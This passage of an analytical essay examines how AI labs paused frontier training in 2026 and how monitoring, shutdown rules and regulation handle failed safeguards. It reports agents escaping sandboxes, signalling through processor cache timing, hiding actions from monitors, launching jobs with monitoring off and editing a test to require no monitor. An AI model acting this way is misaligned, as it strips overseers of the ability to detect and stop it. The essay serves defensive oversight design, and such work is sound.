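| When the main work resumed | 28 August | 1 October |

The first pause ended in stages. OpenAI soon restored a limited way for models to run code, then decided job by job which research could resume. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting for more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into these first. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, reports that the company had restarted the largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

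The September pause has also ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. The company announced this three weeks later, on 23 October.

No regulator ordered either pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra. In its August and September posts, OpenAI attributes the decisions to "we" and does not name the person or committee responsible. Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended the slowdown in remarks to the journalist Alex Heath, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. He said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", a more direct admission than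 anything in the August post.

OpenAI has a clearer rule for stopping a single job. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. An unresolved alarm should therefore stop the job, as an unanswered approval request does in Sharma and Shah's architecture. The job keeps running during those 30 minutes, though, so the rule fails closed only after a delay.

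OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) it covers. Suppose each job needs one chip and its monitoring needs another fifth of a chip. A laboratory with 120 chips can then run 100 monitored jobs. If it loses 10 of the 20 monitoring chips, it could keep running all 100 jobs and leave 50 unmonitored. Or it could move some of the remaining chips to monitoring and run 91 jobs, only nine fewer, with all of them monitored. The ordering rule requires the second choice.

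### How good was the evidence for restarting?

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. These weaknesses let agents escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that in one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through timing differences in a processor's cache, without using a network or shared files.

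OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also concluded that frontier training should have no internet access for now. Models practise on stored copies of web pages instead. This is bounded degradation, because the models lose live information and the ability to affect outside systems, but they can still learn to search and read.

The tests support the decision to restart but leave some doubt. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a route that takes more effort could still exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.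 OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

Using strong models to attack containment is also risky because a successful attack may reach systems outside the laboratory. The benefit probably outweighs the risk if engineers supervise the tests closely, since ordinary training could trigger the same flaws unexpectedly. But these tests should have stricter limits and more observers than the work they are meant to make safe.

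### Software that started without a monitor

On 20 October, OpenAI published a report on two internal coding jobs from 3 and 6 October, just after the restart. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that the company had also seen several cases in which an agent that was still being monitored launched new software with monitoring turned off. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in how it enforced monitoring on jobs that its agents start.

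*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) notes that OpenAI listed no affected outside parties. OpenAI didn't give either incident its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and neither job stopped automatically. A safeguard can therefore disappear without any immediate damage, much as Microsoft's logs disappeared in 2024.

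The gap matters more when one job launches another. If each launch independently has a 1% chance of dropping the monitor, a chain of 50 launches has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of losing it at least once. A simple remedy is to forbid any job from starting another with less monitoring than its own. The requirement then passes down the chain, even if the agent forgets or misreads its instructions.

A job should not start without a working monitor, and the check has to cover more than whether the monitor is running. In one of the October jobs, the monitor kept recording its findings, but no alerts reached staff. In the other, the software's own test had required a monitor, but the new version required that there be none. A condition offers little protection if it is stored in code that the agent can edit. *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports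 a similar warning from a cybersecurity researcher.

A laboratory could enforce the condition with a separate program, called a launcher, that agents have no permission to change:

1. Before a job starts, the launcher checks that a monitor covers it and refuses to start it otherwise.
2. The launcher triggers a harmless test violation and waits for the alert to reach the team on duty.
3. While the job runs, the monitor sends the launcher a signal every minute. If five signals in a row are missing, the launcher saves the job's state and pauses it.
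4. Only the security team can change who receives alerts.

The second step would catch an empty recipient list at the start, and the fourth would prevent an agent from emptying it later. The launcher should also repeat the test alert periodically, because a monitor can keep sending its regular signal while its alerts reach no one.

Pausing a training run does little harm compared with stopping a car or an aircraft. Developers regularly save a model's state during training, so a run that saves every half hour loses at most half an hour of work. If the run uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, half an hour of work costs $15,000. A monitor outage that pauses every job at once would cost more and also interrupt safety research. Companies can reduce that risk by running separate copies of the monitor for different groups of jobs, as Cloudflare did with some of its services.

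### What OpenAI has required since

OpenAI already required an automated reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. After the October incidents, it gave the reviewer specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. The new instructions should help immediately, but the reviewer can make mistakes, as Claude Code's classifier does. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures.

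OpenAI plans a stronger requirement. Every category of workload will need a "monitoring safety case", and the company will automatically terminate any that falls short. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's plan would require part of such an argument for internal jobs, before release is even considered.

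Suppose a team wants to train a model to repair software. In its monitoring safety case, the team might claim that staff can stop any escape before it reaches another network. The evidence could include a map of everything the training job can start, the results of tests with planted violations, and the time staff took to stop each one. If the map omitted one service, the claim would be unproven and the job wouldn't run.

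The case would also need an expiry date, because evidence from the first week of training may not apply to a model that has since learned to find new flaws. The laboratory could repeat the tests whenever the model passes a set level of ability, and pause the run if it fails them. Otherwise, the weaker model's approval would still cover the stronger one, which is a form of failing stale.

OpenAI's customers don't all receive the same protection. In OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, the company explains that coverage depends on how a customer's software sends its requests:

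| Type of request | Monitored? | Can the system stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with certain ways of preserving the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Other Responses API requests | Yes | No, though it can send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

In the second row, stopping a dangerous action depends on someone at the customer's company reading the alert. Even in the first row, an action may finish before the monitor identifies a concern, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

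### Anthropic's changed pledge

In July, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had exposed three outside organisations to its models. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a formal policy commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

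Commitments to halt AI development if safeguards were insufficient were once common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* examined three companies' policies and found that all three set conditions for halting.

Anthropic gives competition as its reason for the change. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose customers, influence and access to the advanced models it needs for safety research. A pause by one company could then make the world less safe, even if that company's own work became safer.

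OpenAI stated a different position in September, when its post on Astra said that responsible development requires "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". Altman told Heath that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. But OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a competitive exception. The company can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's.

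The argument from competition is strongest against a long pause by one company. If a company is three months ahead of its rivals, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of its lead, while a six-month pause puts it three months behind. The argument also depends on rivals being less careful and not pausing themselves. Neither is certain, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work within weeks of each other.

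The possibility that a rival will be careless is also a poor reason to keep running an experiment whose containment has just failed. A breach during training can harm outsiders immediately, whichever company later builds the most powerful model. If OpenAI had continued in September because a rival might also be careless, two laboratories could have been unsafe instead of one.

Anthropic's August pause shows that a company can stop without having promised to. A promise matters most when stopping would be expensive and the company would prefer to continue. An exception for close competition is likely to apply at those times, so it weakens the promise in the same way that an exception for logging outages weakens a policy of recording every payment.

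A published promise can also have legal force. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. A company that removes a pledge to pause from its framework therefore removes a duty that the state might otherwise have enforced.

### Agents that act faster than people can intervene

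A pledge to pause is useful only if someone can stop the system in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries to a coding agent inside an imagined AI company. One of its constraints requires the company to detect when a model's capability or autonomy exceeds what its safeguards were designed for, then either improve the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover.

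A model can exceed its safeguards by acting faster than people can stop it. In one of the paper's scenarios, staff correctly decide to stop an agent, but the command arrives after the harm. A slow approval procedure or a delayed alert is enough to cause this, even if nothing breaks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports the same concern from a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants.

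The constraint can be expressed in terms of time. Let d be the time from an agent's first forbidden step to an alert, r the time from the alert until the agent has actually stopped, and h the time from the first forbidden step to serious harm. Staff can prevent the harm only if

d + r < h.

If this doesn't hold, the company must speed up its response or slow down the system. It can slow the system by limiting how many actions an agent takes each minute, running fewer agents, or holding irreversible actions until a person has reviewed them.

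OpenAI has published some of these times. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had used the full 30 minutes to decide and then stopped the agents at once, d + r would have been one hour and h more than 30 hours.

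That margin is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after learning how this incident had unfolded, so an unfamiliar attack might be harder to detect. The margin would also disappear if a later model were 40 times as fast, because it would reach the same point in about 46 minutes, before a one-hour response had finished. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

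The September incident provides a measurement from real work. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Those 18 minutes cover d and only the beginning of r, since starting a review doesn't stop a training run. A useful record would give the time when the agent could no longer act.

The average response time can also mislead. If staff stop 19 agents in 20 minutes each and the twentieth in five hours, the average is 34 minutes, but the twentieth agent has five hours to do harm. Companies should therefore compare h with their slowest response times, including those at night. Unannounced drills with planted violations would let them collect this data without waiting for real incidents.

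Carlucci and colleagues propose other measurements that an auditor could request, including the share of activity under monitoring and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They also propose comparing the volume of agent-written code with reviewers' capacity and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. Suppose reviewers can read 400 changes a day properly and agents submit 600. The company can limit agents to 400, hire more reviewers or let reviewers skim. Skimming maintains the agents' output but weakens oversight. To detect skimming, the company could plant 50 known faults a month and reduce the number of agent changes if reviewers began to miss more of the faults.

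Publishing all these figures could help an attacker find weak points, so the paper suggests publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

In the public documents they studied, Carlucci and colleagues also found someone with authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Companies may assign that power internally without publishing it. The safest division of authority would let any member of the duty team pause a job but require more than one person to restart it, because a mistaken pause is usually much easier to correct than a mistaken restart.

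The analysis describes a generic company reconstructed from public sources, and the researchers haven't confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. Some of those sources describe monitoring that begins only after an agent's session ends. OpenAI's newer system checks a model's internal activity at every token, so the delay should now be shorter.

### Which rules require an order of failure?

Most official rules and standards call for organisations to keep records, allow human intervention or build systems that withstand faults. Few require a system to reduce its work when one of those protections fails. The rules for vehicles and the NIST control on failed audit logs leave similar choices to the organisation.

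| Provision | Who must follow it | What it requires when something fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logging, but no set response if logging fails |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The same | A way for people to stop the system safely, but no automatic stop |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The same | Resilience |
| NIST SP 800-53, SC-24 | US federal agencies, for high-impact systems | An order of failure that the organisation chooses |
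| OWASP Top 10 (2025), category A10 | Nobody directly | Failing closed, mainly within a single operation |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (October 2026) | Nobody; they are voluntary | A shutdown policy for the loss of monitoring |

The three EU articles apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the articles' duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so these articles wouldn't have required either of OpenAI's pauses.

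Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A regulator could argue that a system running with a broken logger no longer meets this requirement, but the article doesn't require the provider to stop it. Article 14 requires that a person be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure, which helps when someone is watching and notices a problem. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup or "fail-safe" plans as one way to do this. A provider could satisfy Article 15 with a second model that keeps the service running while the audit log is down, but this would break the ordering rule.

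Other parts of EU law and California's statute apply more directly to the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's process for both laws covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal use that could lead to models circumventing oversight. The words "in some cases" leave the company considerable discretion over internal use.

NIST's control SC-24, "Fail in Known State", is closer to the ordering rule. It requires an organisation to list particular failures, name the state that the system will enter after each one, and specify which information the system must preserve. For the accounts agent, the organisation might specify that if the policy engine stops responding, the agent makes no payments and keeps the queue and the audit log. SC-24 requires the organisation to choose this state in advance, but it would also permit a state in which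 payments continue without the check.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its list of leading web-application risks in 2025. The category includes failing open, and OWASP advises failing closed by fully undoing any operation that can't finish. For instance, if a payment fails after the agent has reduced the supplier's balance, the software should restore the balance. This advice would have helped with the unreadable warnings in Wang's experiments, but it is less useful for deciding which parts of a service should continue during an outage. A customer can make the advice binding by writing it into a contract.

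The strongest provision for failed safeguards is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they call for shutdown policies covering unintended activity, failed controls, and monitor outages or tampering. Losing a monitor is therefore a reason to consider stopping, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. But the operator writes the policy and could choose to wait an hour before acting.

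Under the practices, operators should also confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), they should start or resume work only when leadership is satisfied with the risk. This gives the decision to people who also answer for revenue and release dates. The agencies recommend independent auditors, whose findings would help outsiders check that judgement.

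OpenAI couldn't have followed this advice, because it restarted its training two weeks before the agencies published it. A check on 1 October might have found every monitor working and still not have prevented the failures of 3 and 6 October, because the monitoring changed after the restart. The same check would have to run whenever an agent launches a job or changes the software that monitors it.
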